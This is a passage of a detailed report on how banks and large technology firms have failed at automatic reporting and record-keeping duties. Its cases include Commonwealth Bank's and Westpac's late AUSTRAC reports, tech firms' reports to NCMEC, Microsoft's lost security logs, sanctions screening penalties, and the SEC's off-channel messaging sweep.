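Two large Australian banks failed at the simplest kind of reporting duty, where software should send a report whenever a transaction meets a fixed rule. Commonwealth Bank was late with about 53,500 threshold reports on cash deposits made between 2012 and 2015. Westpac was late with about 19.5 million reports on international transfers, nearly all of them from 2013 to 2018. Commonwealth Bank paid a penalty of A$700 million in 2018, and Westpac paid A$1.3 billion in 2020. Nobody at either bank seems to have meant to hide these transactions, whereas managers at Binance and at Danske's Estonian branch hid what they were doing. The software skipped the transactions, and for years neither bank properly compared the reports it sent with the transactions that required them.

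The Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC) receives such reports and enforces the reporting law, much as FinCEN does in the United States. Each bank agreed on a statement of facts with AUSTRAC, and a Federal Court judge then approved the penalty they jointly proposed. The parties agreed that none of the breaches was deliberate. The banks had an interest in that wording, but the technical explanations support it.

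### One missing transaction code

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank began installing machines that count a cash deposit and credit it to an account at once. People could deposit cash anonymously at any hour, and the account holder could immediately send the money abroad. Australian law requires a threshold report within ten business days on any cash transaction of A$10,000 or more. The bank set up software to find deposits with transaction code 5022 or 4013 and produce a report whenever the cash reached that amount. The process worked when the bank tested it at launch.

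That June, the bank learned that its online banking service was showing an error message after cash-only deposits. Around November 2012, it introduced a third code, 5000, for some cash deposits to remove the message. Nobody added the new code to the search, according to the agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018). From November 5, 2012 to September 1, 2015, deposits with code 5000 did not automatically produce a report, however large.

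The bank missed 53,506 reportable deposits in this way, worth A$624.7 million. In *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia's judgment against Commonwealth Bank, the judge noted that this was about 95% of the reportable transactions through the machines. But it was only 2.3% of the roughly 2.3 million threshold reports that the bank filed for that period. The monthly total never fell noticeably because the bank was filing about 68,000 reports a month, the missing ones averaged fewer than 1,600, and the error began when the bank had only about 58 machines. Anyone who had looked at the machines separately would have seen that hardly any of their large deposits had a report.

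### How AUSTRAC noticed two missing reports

AUSTRAC discovered the gap through a suspicious activity report (called a suspicious matter report in Australian law) that the bank filed on August 7, 2015. The report mentioned two large deposits through the machines. AUSTRAC could not find the two matching threshold reports and contacted the bank on August 11. The bank told AUSTRAC about the wider problem on September 8 and had filed all the missing reports by September 24. Nobody had noticed the gap for almost three years, but the bank was able to clear the backlog in about six weeks because it still had the data.

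The two reporting duties overlapped, so a report that depended on an employee's judgment exposed a fault in the automatic reports. This was partly luck. The bank had been reporting suspected laundering through the machines since March 2014, and those reports presumably covered some deposits over the threshold, but nobody followed up on a mismatch for another 17 months.

Commonwealth Bank added code 5000 to the search in September 2015 but did not begin matching the machines' deposits to reports until September 2017, a month after AUSTRAC sued. In the meantime, it set up a way for the teams involved to tell each other about software changes that might affect the reports. This was a sensible response to the original mistake, but it still relied on people recognizing which changes mattered.

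The bank's transaction monitoring had a similar fault. In October 2012, an error in merging data from two systems left the account type blank for 778,370 accounts. Some monitoring rules applied only to personal accounts and others only to commercial ones, so they did not work properly on accounts with no type. The bank discovered the error itself in June 2014 and corrected the code that September, but did not finish filling in the missing account types until October 2015. Nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored. The bank now checks for blank account types every week.

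### Westpac's batches of foreign payments

Westpac had to report instructions to transfer money into or out of Australia, whatever the amount, within ten business days. Banks send most international transfer instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network, in a standard message with one payer and one recipient. Westpac also let some foreign banks send it files containing many payments, which it then made through Australia's domestic payment system. It had developed this service for government pensions, and companies later used it to pay suppliers.

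Each foreign bank formatted its files differently, so Westpac needed a separate converter for each to turn the payments into reports. In July 2011 it installed working converters for several banks. AUSTRAC's *Statement of Agreed Facts and Admissions* (2020) states that staff were unsure whether the next software release, in August, covered a customer identified only as Bank A. It apparently did not, but afterward they believed that reporting had begun. They made the same mistake about Bank B after a release in November. Over the following year about fifteen members of the team left for ANZ, a rival bank, and their departure may have made it less likely that anyone would check.

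| Source of the transfers | Late reports | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A, incoming | 19,378,512 | Reporting never started |
| A US-based payment firm, incoming | 61,717 | Westpac overlooked a change in its legal duty |
| Bank B, incoming | 36,251 | Reporting never started |
| Bank D, incoming | 13,239 | Software fault on non-banking days |
| Bank B, outgoing | 10,771 | Westpac misunderstood the law |
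| LitePay, a Westpac service for small transfers | 2,314 | Several technical faults |
| Bank C, incoming | 37 | Software fault on non-banking days |
| Total | 19,502,841 | |

Bank A alone accounted for more than 99% of the late reports. The total probably understates the whole failure, because the case covers only transfers from November 2013 onward. Westpac received at least 3.4 million payment instructions from Bank A between March 2011 and October 2012, and presumably did not report those on time either.

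In the Federal Court of Australia's judgment against Westpac, *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2020), the judge noted that the bank had failed to report over 72% of its incoming transfers between November 2013 and September 2018. This gap was no easier to notice than Commonwealth Bank's 2.3%, because Westpac had never reported Bank A's transfers and so the number of reports did not fall.

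### Missed chances to find the gap

AUSTRAC asked Westpac about its transfer reports in late 2011, which led to an internal review. The reviewers found many errors in how Westpac reported batched payments but did not notice that most of the reports were missing. In July 2013 AUSTRAC recommended that the bank review the payment instructions it was not reporting. Westpac's internal auditors sent AUSTRAC the results in June 2014. They had not found the missing reports, but they had found that the bank did not adequately understand or monitor the reporting process from beginning to end. Managers took some action, and the auditors closed the issue in January 2016.

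On May 22, 2017, an employee emailed a technology team to ask which foreign banks' transfers Westpac was reporting. A reply the same day identified Bank B as an exception, but nobody told senior managers. On August 8, five days after AUSTRAC sued Commonwealth Bank, a Westpac general manager asked for an urgent review of whether the reports were complete. The timing suggests that the lawsuit prompted the request. During that review, one employee identified that Bank A's transfers were going unreported but did not understand what he had found.

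The executive in charge of anti-money-laundering reporting learned of the problem in May 2018, and Westpac told AUSTRAC on August 15. The agreed facts describe this disclosure as prompt, which is fair if measured from when senior managers found out, but it came almost 15 months after the email about Bank B. Westpac did not finish filing the late reports until late 2019.

### Comparing reports with transactions

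A regulator can notice a late or faulty report, but not one that the software never created. AUSTRAC did not know how many large deposits or foreign transfers a bank had handled, so it could not tell how many reports to expect. Managers at the banks could see that the software was running and sending large numbers of reports. To find the missing reports, someone had to take the transactions from the systems that processed them, pick out those that had to be reported, and match each one to a report. A similar comparison would have revealed TD Bank's unscreened transactions, and cloud providers could compare billing data with compute reports in much the same way.

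Both banks now run this check. Commonwealth Bank reviews mismatches from its deposit machines weekly. In 2019 Westpac introduced a tool that compares payments in its source systems with those that reached its financial crime software and AUSTRAC's reporting website. Both banks had enough money to run such a check earlier. Westpac has spent A$632 million on financial crime compliance since 2014, although it admitted that this work was still under-resourced. AUSTRAC's chief executive, Nicole Rose, said that better checks and oversight could have prevented the breaches.

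Westpac's experience with LitePay is good evidence that the comparison works. In July 2019 a monthly check turned up a small number of missing reports, and a full review found all 2,314. Of these, 828 dated from November 2018, three months after Westpac had admitted the larger failure. A software update had disrupted payments, and staff had marked them "complete" by hand, which stopped the automatic process that created the reports. The same kind of unnoticed failure had therefore recurred while Westpac was repairing the first one, but this time the bank found it within eight months.

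The check works only if it starts from a full list of transactions. If Commonwealth Bank had picked out deposits using the same two codes as its reporting software, every deposit on the list would have had a report and the check would have shown nothing wrong.

Someone also has to decide correctly which transactions the law covers. Westpac did not report Bank B's outgoing transfers because staff thought the files it sent to Bank B were account statements, which did not count as transfer instructions. It missed the US-based firm's transfers because that firm had taken over an existing customer, and the change of owner created a new duty to report. These two mistakes accounted for only about 0.4% of the late reports but roughly 7% of the money involved. A software comparison built on the same understanding of the law would not have caught either mistake.

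### Missing names and lost reference numbers

Westpac filed another 76,144 reports on time but without the payer's name. In most, the name field contained a note that the foreign bank had not supplied the name. In the rest, the field was blank or held a string of letters or numbers. Software can catch a missing name much more easily than the wrong names in TD Bank's reports on Da Ying Sze's deposits. Westpac has since added a tool that checks each report against the required contents.

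Westpac also lost some information about where transfers came from. When AUSTRAC sued, its *Westpac concise statement* (2019) accused the bank of failing to "keep records relating to the origin" of some transfers. This sounds worse than what the parties later agreed had happened. For 3,516,238 payments from Bank A, Westpac kept the names of the sender and recipient, the amount and the recipient's account details, but lost the reference number that Bank A had given each payment. The law required Westpac to keep the number for seven years, and investigators could have used it to trace the money quickly.

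Westpac lost the reference numbers because both of its backup systems failed. Most of the numbers disappeared around the end of 2012, when the bank changed one system while staff were recording over old data on the other's magnetic tapes. Later, the first system's quarterly backup copied only the previous 90 days, so it missed a day or two in longer quarters. By then, the other system was keeping its monthly backups for only 12 months. Westpac did not notice these failures for more than six years. It still had the payment data, so it could eventually file its late reports, but it cannot recover the reference numbers unless Bank A kept them.

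### What the late reports contained

About 3% of Commonwealth Bank's late reports (1,656) concerned laundering syndicates that the federal police were investigating or accounts connected with those investigations. The deposits in these reports totalled about A$17.5 million. Another six reports concerned five customers whom the bank had assessed as a possible terrorism risk. AUSTRAC had some information about the 130 customers in the case, because the bank filed at least 264 suspicious activity reports on them, but timely threshold reports would have given investigators many more dates and amounts.

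The transfers in Westpac's late reports seem to have been much more ordinary. The consultancy Promontory reviewed nearly all the transfers, and its analysis led Westpac to file only four suspicious activity reports, though each may cover many payments. The clearest harm was to tax collection, because more than 5.7 million of the late reports, covering A$2.9 billion, arrived too late for the tax office to correct the returns of the people involved.

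The Westpac case also included 262 customers whose payments fitted known patterns for buying child exploitation material. Westpac had reported about 4,773 of this group's transfers to AUSTRAC on time, and only 37 late. The main failure was in Westpac's transaction monitoring, which did not properly check for these patterns even though AUSTRAC had published guidance on them in December 2013.

### How the court priced the late reports

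AUSTRAC counted 53,750 breaches by Commonwealth Bank, and more than 99% of them were late threshold reports. These accounted for A$125 million of the A$700 million penalty, or about A$2,300 per report. The bank's 149 late or missing suspicious activity reports accounted for another A$125 million, or about A$840,000 per report. The rest was for poor monitoring of customers and accounts, and for failing to assess and limit the risks of the deposit machines.

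The maximum penalty for each of Commonwealth Bank's late threshold reports was at least A$11 million, or more than A$580 billion in total. The parties proposed a single penalty for all of them, and the judge agreed. The judge in the Westpac case also accepted that the court could group breaches with a common cause. Westpac had about 360 times as many late reports as Commonwealth Bank but paid less than twice as much.

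Even so, the judge in the Westpac case held that an accidental failure called for a very large penalty, to deter Westpac and other banks. The A$1.3 billion penalty, about US$919 million according to the Library of Congress (2020), was the largest civil penalty in Australian history. It was about 19% of Westpac's profit for the 2019 financial year, while Commonwealth Bank's penalty was about 7% of its 2017 profit.

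## How cloud and technology firms have met duties they already have

The banks' record is only an indirect guide to cloud providers, which sell a different service to different customers. But large technology firms already have to report certain crimes and turn away sanctioned customers, and they keep logs that other companies rely on. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, have made serious mistakes in this work. In 2025 Amazon filed more than a million reports of suspected child abuse images and later withdrew nearly all of them as false. In 2024 Microsoft lost more than two weeks of some customers' security logs.

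None of this work involves compute records, and error rates from reporting abuse images cannot be applied to them. Somebody has to judge what an image shows, whereas a compute record is mostly a measurement that the provider already makes for billing. The cases are better evidence of how carefully these firms perform a duty that earns them nothing, and of who notices their mistakes.

### A duty to report without a duty to search

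US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that makes the reports available to the police. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a firm must report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has actual knowledge of an apparent crime. It does not have to monitor its users or search for such material. It has "sole discretion" over what to put in the report, including whether to identify the user. Congress added the words "sole discretion" in 2018, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

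Banks have a much heavier duty than online services. They must report what they have "reason to suspect", and FinCEN can fine them for lacking a program that would find it. An online service can legally choose not to look for abuse material, and if it never looks, it will rarely have anything to report.

The law allows firms to search private messages but does not require them to. A Stanford report quoted by Techdirt attributes this to the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches without a warrant. A firm that searched messages because a law made it do so might count as an agent of the government.

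Congress strengthened the duty in May 2024 with the REPORT Act (U.S. Congress, *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, 2024). Firms must now preserve the contents of a report for one year instead of 90 days. The year starts only when a firm files a report, so the law does not make firms keep anything about users they have not reported. The maximum fine for a first knowing and willful failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for firms with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. For later failures, the limits are $1 million and $850,000 respectively.

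The Act also made firms report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means persuading a child into sexual acts over the internet. Coffren (2025), in *Testimony of Lauren Coffren*, told the Senate that trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. Coffren runs NCMEC's exploited children division and attributes most of the rise in enticement reports to the new duty, since only some firms had reported enticement voluntarily. These crimes may also have become more common, but a tenfold increase in a year suggests that firms had been seeing many cases without reporting them. This is fairly good evidence that technology firms report more when the law requires it.

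### Why report counts differ so much

More than 2,000 firms have registered with NCMEC to file reports, but NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records that just over 300 filed any in 2025. Five of them sent more than three quarters of the year's 21.3 million reports.

Firms of similar size can file very different numbers of reports. In 2023 Meta filed more than 30.6 million, Google 1.47 million and Apple 267, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office (*West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*). Binance filed no suspicious activity reports, which was strong evidence that it was breaking the law, because it had a duty to look for suspicious activity. Apple's 267 reports are weaker evidence, since the law lets a firm decide how hard to look. West Virginia therefore sued Apple in February 2026 under consumer-protection law, arguing that Apple chose not to use available detection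 technology. KION reports that Apple has also been criticized for years for not doing enough to protect the privacy of users' photos and documents.

A firm can also reduce the number of reports it files by redesigning its service. Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of bundling reports about the same viral image, but Coffren calculates that about 7 million of the drop had other causes. She blames reduced reporting by a handful of platforms and the spread of end-to-end encryption. Encryption benefits users, but it also prevents a company from reading the messages it carries, and so from gaining the knowledge that triggers its duty to report.

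A large number of reports does not show that a firm is doing well, either. In March 2026 NCMEC sent Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, a list of problems at eight firms that together filed 81% of the 2025 reports. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarizes the list.

| Firm | Reports in 2025 (approximate) | One of NCMEC's main complaints |
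|---|---|---|
| Meta | 11 million | Inconsistent reports on enticement and trafficking |
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routine reports of unrelated content |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Little substance in reports about chats |
| Discord | 490,000 | No location or account details for people in reported chats |
| X.AI | 135,000 | Too little user information in over 90% of reports at first |
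| Grindr | 111,000 | Location in only 4% of reports |
| Roblox | 65,000 | Very few reports of sadistic exploitation |

Meta's problems affected nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking. NCMEC received 1.4 million enticement reports from all sources that year, so much of the increase that followed the REPORT Act consisted of poor-quality reports. Meta (2026) wrote to Grassley that it was disappointed by how NCMEC had described its reporting.

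The share of Grindr's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) that contained any location information fell from about 35% in 2024 to 4%. Without a location, NCMEC can pass a report to federal agencies but cannot send it to local police. NCMEC can easily spot these gaps by counting the empty fields.

Missing reports are harder to detect, but NCMEC detected them at Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, by comparing the company's reports with those from the public. Roblox had sent very few reports of sadistic online exploitation, in which groups coerce children into harming themselves or others, relative to the number the public sent about the platform. AUSTRAC caught Commonwealth Bank's missing threshold reports in a similar way.

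### Amazon's million reports from AI training data

Amazon collects images and videos from the public web to train its AI models. Before using them, it scans for known abuse material by comparing each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known images. In 2025 the scan produced 1,098,047 matches. Amazon removed the files from its training data and reported every match to NCMEC.

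The police could not act on any of these reports, because none gave a location or a suspect. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack enough detail (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). None of this broke the reporting law, which lets firms decide what to include in a report. Part of the complaint is also a little unfair to Amazon, since a file copied from a public website may have no identifiable user. But Amazon could have recorded the web address, which NCMEC needs to get an image taken down.

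The reports also misled people about AI. NCMEC counted 440,419 reports connected with generative AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in the whole of 2024. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford CIS, wrote that about 380,000 of them came from Amazon and that it was unclear from public accounts what the figure meant. Many readers would have assumed that it counted images made with AI. Coffren told the Senate in December 2025 that part of the increase came from a few AI companies screening for known material, but added that the volume they found "underscores the prevalence of offenders utilizing AI technology". Most of that volume apparently came from Amazon's scans of the public web, which are not evidence of how offenders use AI.

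On April 22, 2026, two weeks after Grassley wrote to the company, Amazon (2026) replied that human reviewers had found 99.60% of the matches to abuse material to be false. The reviewers confirmed 4,376, and Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports. Without the withdrawn reports, NCMEC's total for 2025 would be about 20.3 million, slightly below the 2024 figure instead of above it.

NCMEC had little chance of discovering the errors itself. Amazon's reports did not include the files, so NCMEC could see that details were missing but could not check whether the images were illegal. Amazon, which had access to the material, found the errors in a review.

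Amazon already knew how to avoid bad reports. It says that human reviewers verify each match in its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, and that it reported 21,437 images from that service in 2025. It did not apply the same check to its training data until 2026. The law probably encouraged this, since a firm risks a fine for knowingly leaving out a report but faces no penalty for sending a million bad ones, which NCMEC and the police then have to deal with.

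Amazon also gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it could find them, so some of the missing detail could be recovered. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. That puts NCMEC in an awkward position when it has to judge Amazon's reports, although it did criticize the company by name.

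### Public pressure instead of fines

No firm is publicly known to have paid a fine under this law for failing to report. The law's wording makes such a case hard to bring, because prosecutors would have to prove that a firm actually knew about the material and willfully failed to report it, whereas FinCEN needs to show only recklessness to fine a bank. Filing a vague report or deciding not to search does not violate the law. NCMEC cannot impose fines because it is a private organization, so enforcement is up to the Attorney General.

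Publicity has had more effect. NCMEC wrote to Grassley in August 2026 that all eight firms had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people confirm each match from the public web and includes the file and its web address in the report. Discord sends fewer irrelevant reports, and Meta has fixed a fault that produced about 3,900 duplicate reports.

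Grassley's office credits his inquiry for these changes, but some began earlier. X.AI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller user information after NCMEC complained to X.AI's sister company, X Corp., in 2025. NCMEC had also seen better reports from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in early 2026, before Grassley wrote to the eight firms in April. The inquiry probably sped up changes at firms that had been ignoring NCMEC. TikTok, for instance, had told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities and could not say when it would stop sending unrelated content. By August it was talking with NCMEC every two weeks.

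Grindr has resubmitted about 7,000 reports with new location data and promised to do the same for about 54,000 more. The resubmissions resemble a bank's lookback and suggest that Grindr had location data when it filed the original reports but did not include it.

### How Microsoft lost its customers' security logs

A security log records who signed in to a system and what they did there. Companies that rent Microsoft's cloud services use these logs to detect intruders and work out what they took. Microsoft failed to collect some of these logs between September 2 and September 19, 2024.

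Programs called monitoring agents collect log events on Microsoft's machines and upload them to a central platform. When Microsoft changed the logging software to fix a different problem, it introduced a bug that sent some agents into a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other and none can continue. According to Microsoft's review, quoted by CISO2CISO, these agents kept collecting events and storing them locally but stopped uploading them. Restarting an agent cleared the deadlock, and it could then upload the events it still had stored. But if the local storage filled up before the restart, new events overwrote the oldest ones, which Microsoft could not recover.

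The fault affected Microsoft Entra, which manages sign-ins, and security products such as Sentinel and Defender for Cloud, according to Cybersecurity Dive. For some services, the gaps continued past September 19. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* lists potentially incomplete sign-in logs from September 5 to October 3. Microsoft attributed the loss to the bug, not an attack, but a customer with missing logs cannot easily rule out a break-in during those weeks.

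Microsoft took several days to notice the bug. Its message to customers, quoted by Business Insider, said the bug "only affected the collection of log events" and did not interrupt any service. Customers therefore had no outage to report. Microsoft said it had told everyone affected, but security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of at least two companies with missing logs that had not received a notification.

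This was at least the second gap in Microsoft's sign-in logs that year. For 40 days from June 19, some customers could not see the final result of certain sign-in attempts that used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024) reproduces the notice in which Microsoft blamed a configuration change in a recent software release.

Microsoft's log loss is the closest of these cases to a failure of compute records, because software makes both kinds of record automatically and in huge numbers. Microsoft lost the logs even though it had a commercial reason to keep them, since customers use them to protect their own systems. The cause resembles Commonwealth Bank's missing transaction code, but Commonwealth Bank could still send its reports late, while Microsoft had no second copy of the overwritten events.

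Billing data may be more reliable than security logs, because a provider that stopped recording usage would lose revenue, and customers would dispute their bills if it recorded too much. The September fault did not affect billing, so it is no evidence of how often billing data goes missing.

### Sanctions screening at Amazon and Microsoft

American firms may not do business with people on the government's sanctions lists, and they may sell very little to places such as Iran and Crimea. Large firms comply by using software to compare customers' names and addresses with the lists. This screening is similar to a bank's know-your-customer check, and Amazon and Microsoft have both paid penalties for doing it badly.

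OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, settled with Amazon in July 2020 over orders placed between 2011 and 2018. Amazon's software failed to flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea" because it didn't recognize the city's name or the alternative spelling of Crimea. It also let through orders for Iranian embassies in other countries. In several hundred cases, it missed sanctioned people whose names and addresses were spelled correctly.

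Amazon was also late in reporting several hundred transactions involving Crimea. An OFAC license allowed these transactions only on the condition that firms reported them, so the license did not cover the ones Amazon reported late, and they became violations. This is a useful way to enforce a reporting duty, because a firm that fails to report loses its permission to do the business. But most of the case concerned cheap retail goods and services, so it is weak evidence about Amazon's cloud business.

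Microsoft's April 2023 settlement is more relevant because it involved software and related services. Microsoft paid OFAC and the Commerce Department's export-control office about $3.3 million. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, mostly involving sanctioned Russian companies or customers in Crimea. Microsoft often sold through resellers and did not obtain complete information about who would use the software, the same problem Binance had with its brokers.

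Microsoft's screening also missed names written in Cyrillic and companies that were not on a sanctions list but were owned by one that was. In at least one case, the screening rejected a subsidiary of a sanctioned Russian company, but an employee of Microsoft's Russian business then arranged orders for it under a false name.

| | Amazon (2020) | Microsoft (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Total penalty | $134,523 | About $3.3 million |
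| Value of the transactions in OFAC's case | About $269,000 | About $12.1 million |
| Firm's annual revenue | $386 billion | $212 billion |
| Time needed to earn the penalty in revenue | 11 seconds | 8 minutes |

OFAC could have fined Amazon more than $1 billion and Microsoft about $400 million. It asked for far less because both firms had disclosed the violations themselves and it did not consider either case egregious. The discount is sensible, since firms would disclose fewer violations if doing so led to heavy penalties. But each firm paid less than the value of the transactions involved, whereas Danske paid about ten times what it had earned from its non-resident customers. Penalties this small give firms this large almost no financial reason to improve their screening, although both also had to consider their reputations and the risk of a harsher penalty next time.

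## How common such failures are and whether penalties reduce them

The public knows about the failures at TD Bank, Binance and Danske Bank because someone detected them. A list of such cases leaves out both the firms that reported properly and the firms whose failures nobody noticed, so even a long list cannot show how often reporting firms fail.

Judging all firms by the ones that were caught introduces selection bias. Leaving out the firms that comply makes failure look more common than it is, and leaving out undetected failures makes it look rarer. The firms that get caught may also leave better evidence, as Binance's staff did in their chats. A more discreet exchange would have been harder to prosecute.

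The cases show that a very large failure can last a decade at a bank under regular examination. To estimate how often this happens, someone has to check firms that were not chosen on suspicion.

### Millions of reports and three penalties

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 335,000 financial institutions and other filers sent reports to FinCEN. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million suspicious activity reports three years earlier. FinCEN issued three civil penalties that year, totaling $1.3 billion. TD Bank's penalty made up almost all of that amount. The other two were against Brink's, which transports cash, and a card club at Lake Elsinore in California.

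FinCEN has issued about one penalty for every 110,000 filers, which could mean that nearly all filers comply or that FinCEN catches few of those that don't. The number of reports filed doesn't show which is true either. Commonwealth Bank filed about 2.3 million threshold reports during the years when its software missed 53,506 others.

Routine bank examinations are more informative because federal agencies examine the banks they supervise every 12 to 18 months, whether or not they suspect a violation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2020), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that examiners cited about 23% of banks for violating the Bank Secrecy Act each year from fiscal year 2015 to 2018. The most common violations concerned cash reports, suspicious activity reports and requests to search for named suspects. The agencies told GAO that most of these were technical,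 such as an occasional late cash report at a bank with an otherwise adequate program.

Serious findings were much rarer. Examiners cited banks for violating the compliance program requirement in about 1.4% of examinations. The three agencies that supervise banks other than credit unions took 123 formal enforcement actions over the four years, fewer than one for every 100 of their examinations.

These are probably the best available figures on how common failures are, but they include only the failures that examiners noticed. TD Bank left most of its transactions out of its monitoring software throughout those four years, even though the OCC examined it regularly. A small credit union also has the same weight in the figures as a bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. If serious failures are more common at large banks, they could affect far more than 1.4% of the country's transactions.

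Violation counts also depend on how hard examiners look and how well they record what they find. A 2006 GAO report found that violations generally rose between 2000 and 2004. Congress had tightened the law in 2001 and regulators had improved their tracking systems, so banks had not necessarily become worse at complying.

### Unarchived messages at about a hundred firms

The American securities industry provides the closest thing to an industry-wide test of record-keeping. Rules written long before mobile phones require brokers and many other financial firms to keep their employees' business messages. By 2021, many employees were discussing business by text message or WhatsApp on their own phones, and their firms were not keeping copies.

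JPMorgan admitted to widespread failures of this kind in December 2021 and agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. The SEC then settled with other firms in batches until January 2025, bringing about 100 actions in all, according to *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* by Milbank lawyers Choe and Patrone (2026). The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. The CFTC fined 27 financial institutions a total of $1.237 billion for the same kind of failure, according to FX News Group's *CFTC imposes $30M fine on Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce*.

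The two agencies' penalties total about $3.5 billion, but adding their counts of firms would be misleading because some institutions settled with both. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the total penalties at nearly $3.6 billion and reports that firms admitted their failures and had to hire independent consultants.

Senior employees often took part in these failures. The CFTC (2022) fined affiliates of 12 institutions $796 million and found that they had failed for years to stop employees, "including those at senior levels", from using unapproved apps. The SEC later fined ten firms a combined $79 million and found that supervisors and senior managers were also involved. It said some of these firms had likely deprived it of messages it needed in its investigations, according to FX News Group's *SEC imposes total of $79M in penalties on 10 firms*.

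Global Relay's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms* reports that CFTC investigators examined the personal devices of a sample of employees at US Bank and Oppenheimer, and found that every employee in the sample had broken their firm's communications policy. The article does not give the size of the samples, and Global Relay sells software for archiving messages, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

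Failure seems to have been normal among the firms that regulators investigated. But the regulators chose which firms to pursue and did not publish how many they looked at and cleared, so nobody knows how common failure was among the thousands of brokers and investment advisers in the United States.

Messages are also unusually hard to keep. An employee who prefers WhatsApp can break the rule by sending one message, without any executive deciding to save money or protect a customer. Payment systems record transactions automatically, and TD Bank, Danske and Westpac all kept most of their payment data while failing badly at other duties. The sweep is therefore good evidence about records that depend on employees' habits, but weak evidence about records that software creates in the course of business.

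Large penalties against some firms in the sweep did not stop employees at others from texting. According to the CFTC, the failures at US Bank and Oppenheimer began by 2019 and were still going on when it fined the two firms in 2024, more than two years after JPMorgan's settlement. Employees may have texted less than before, but nobody seems to have measured that.

### Whether the sweep was fair

In September 2024, two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected in a case against the investment bank Qatalyst that firms had no achievable way to comply. Qatalyst had worked on the problem for at least sixteen years, but the SEC faulted it for not monitoring enough to ensure that employees were "always" following its policies. The commissioners replied that "people are not perfect and so compliance will not be perfect" (quoted in Radical Compliance's *Another Take on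 Messaging Apps*). The law firm Morgan Lewis similarly argued in *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) that the SEC seemed to demand perfection when it should have demanded reasonable effort.

This objection has force, because firms have less reason to try to comply if a regulator punishes those that try hard the same way as those that don't. But the SEC varied its penalties widely, so effort could still have lowered a firm's penalty.

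Another complaint was that settlement terms were unequal. Firms that settled before January 2025 generally had to promise specific repairs. An SEC order to carry out such promises automatically disqualifies a broker from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. The broker must then reapply to stay in business and accept closer, more expensive supervision. In January 2025 the SEC settled with twelve more firms for about $63 million but did not order them to carry out the repairs, so they avoided the extra supervision.

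Sixteen firms that had settled earlier asked for the same treatment. Ameriprise, LPL Financial and Raymond James were among them, and each had agreed to pay $50 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Bid to Modify 16 Firms' Texting Fine Orders* (2025). The SEC refused by two votes to one in April 2025 and attributed the requests to "settlor's remorse". Peirce dissented because the agency had not explained why it treated similar firms differently. Apex Clearing, one of the sixteen, went to court and lost in August 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) that better terms for later firms were not a good enough reason to reopen a settlement, but it did not decide whether the difference was fair.

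Under Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, the SEC has disowned the sweep, writing that the cases "identified no direct investor harm" and wasted its resources. That criticism is weaker than it sounds, because no one can tell whether a missing message would have exposed a fraud, and the SEC had earlier written that missing messages had probably hampered its investigations.

The SEC alleges that representatives of Arete, a brokerage, used text messages to hide their sales of an oil and gas investment that turned out to be a fraud. Arete argued that the record-keeping rule was too vague and cited critics within the SEC. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the record-keeping charge. In response to the argument that the whole industry behaved this way, the judge wrote that misconduct is not excused "simply because it recurs".

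The rule still applies, but the SEC rarely brings cases over it alone. Choe and Patrone found no similar SEC settlements after January 2025, and Uyeda told investment advisers in 2026 that the agency would no longer prioritize cases about messages alone (Compliance Week, 2026). FINRA has continued enforcing it on a smaller scale, with a $750,000 fine in January 2026. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC's agenda for October included two proposals on record-keeping, one of them to clarify or remove the rule's vaguest phrase. SIFMA, the industry's main lobby, had sent the SEC survey data that May to support changing the requirements.

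### Tax reporting by employers and banks

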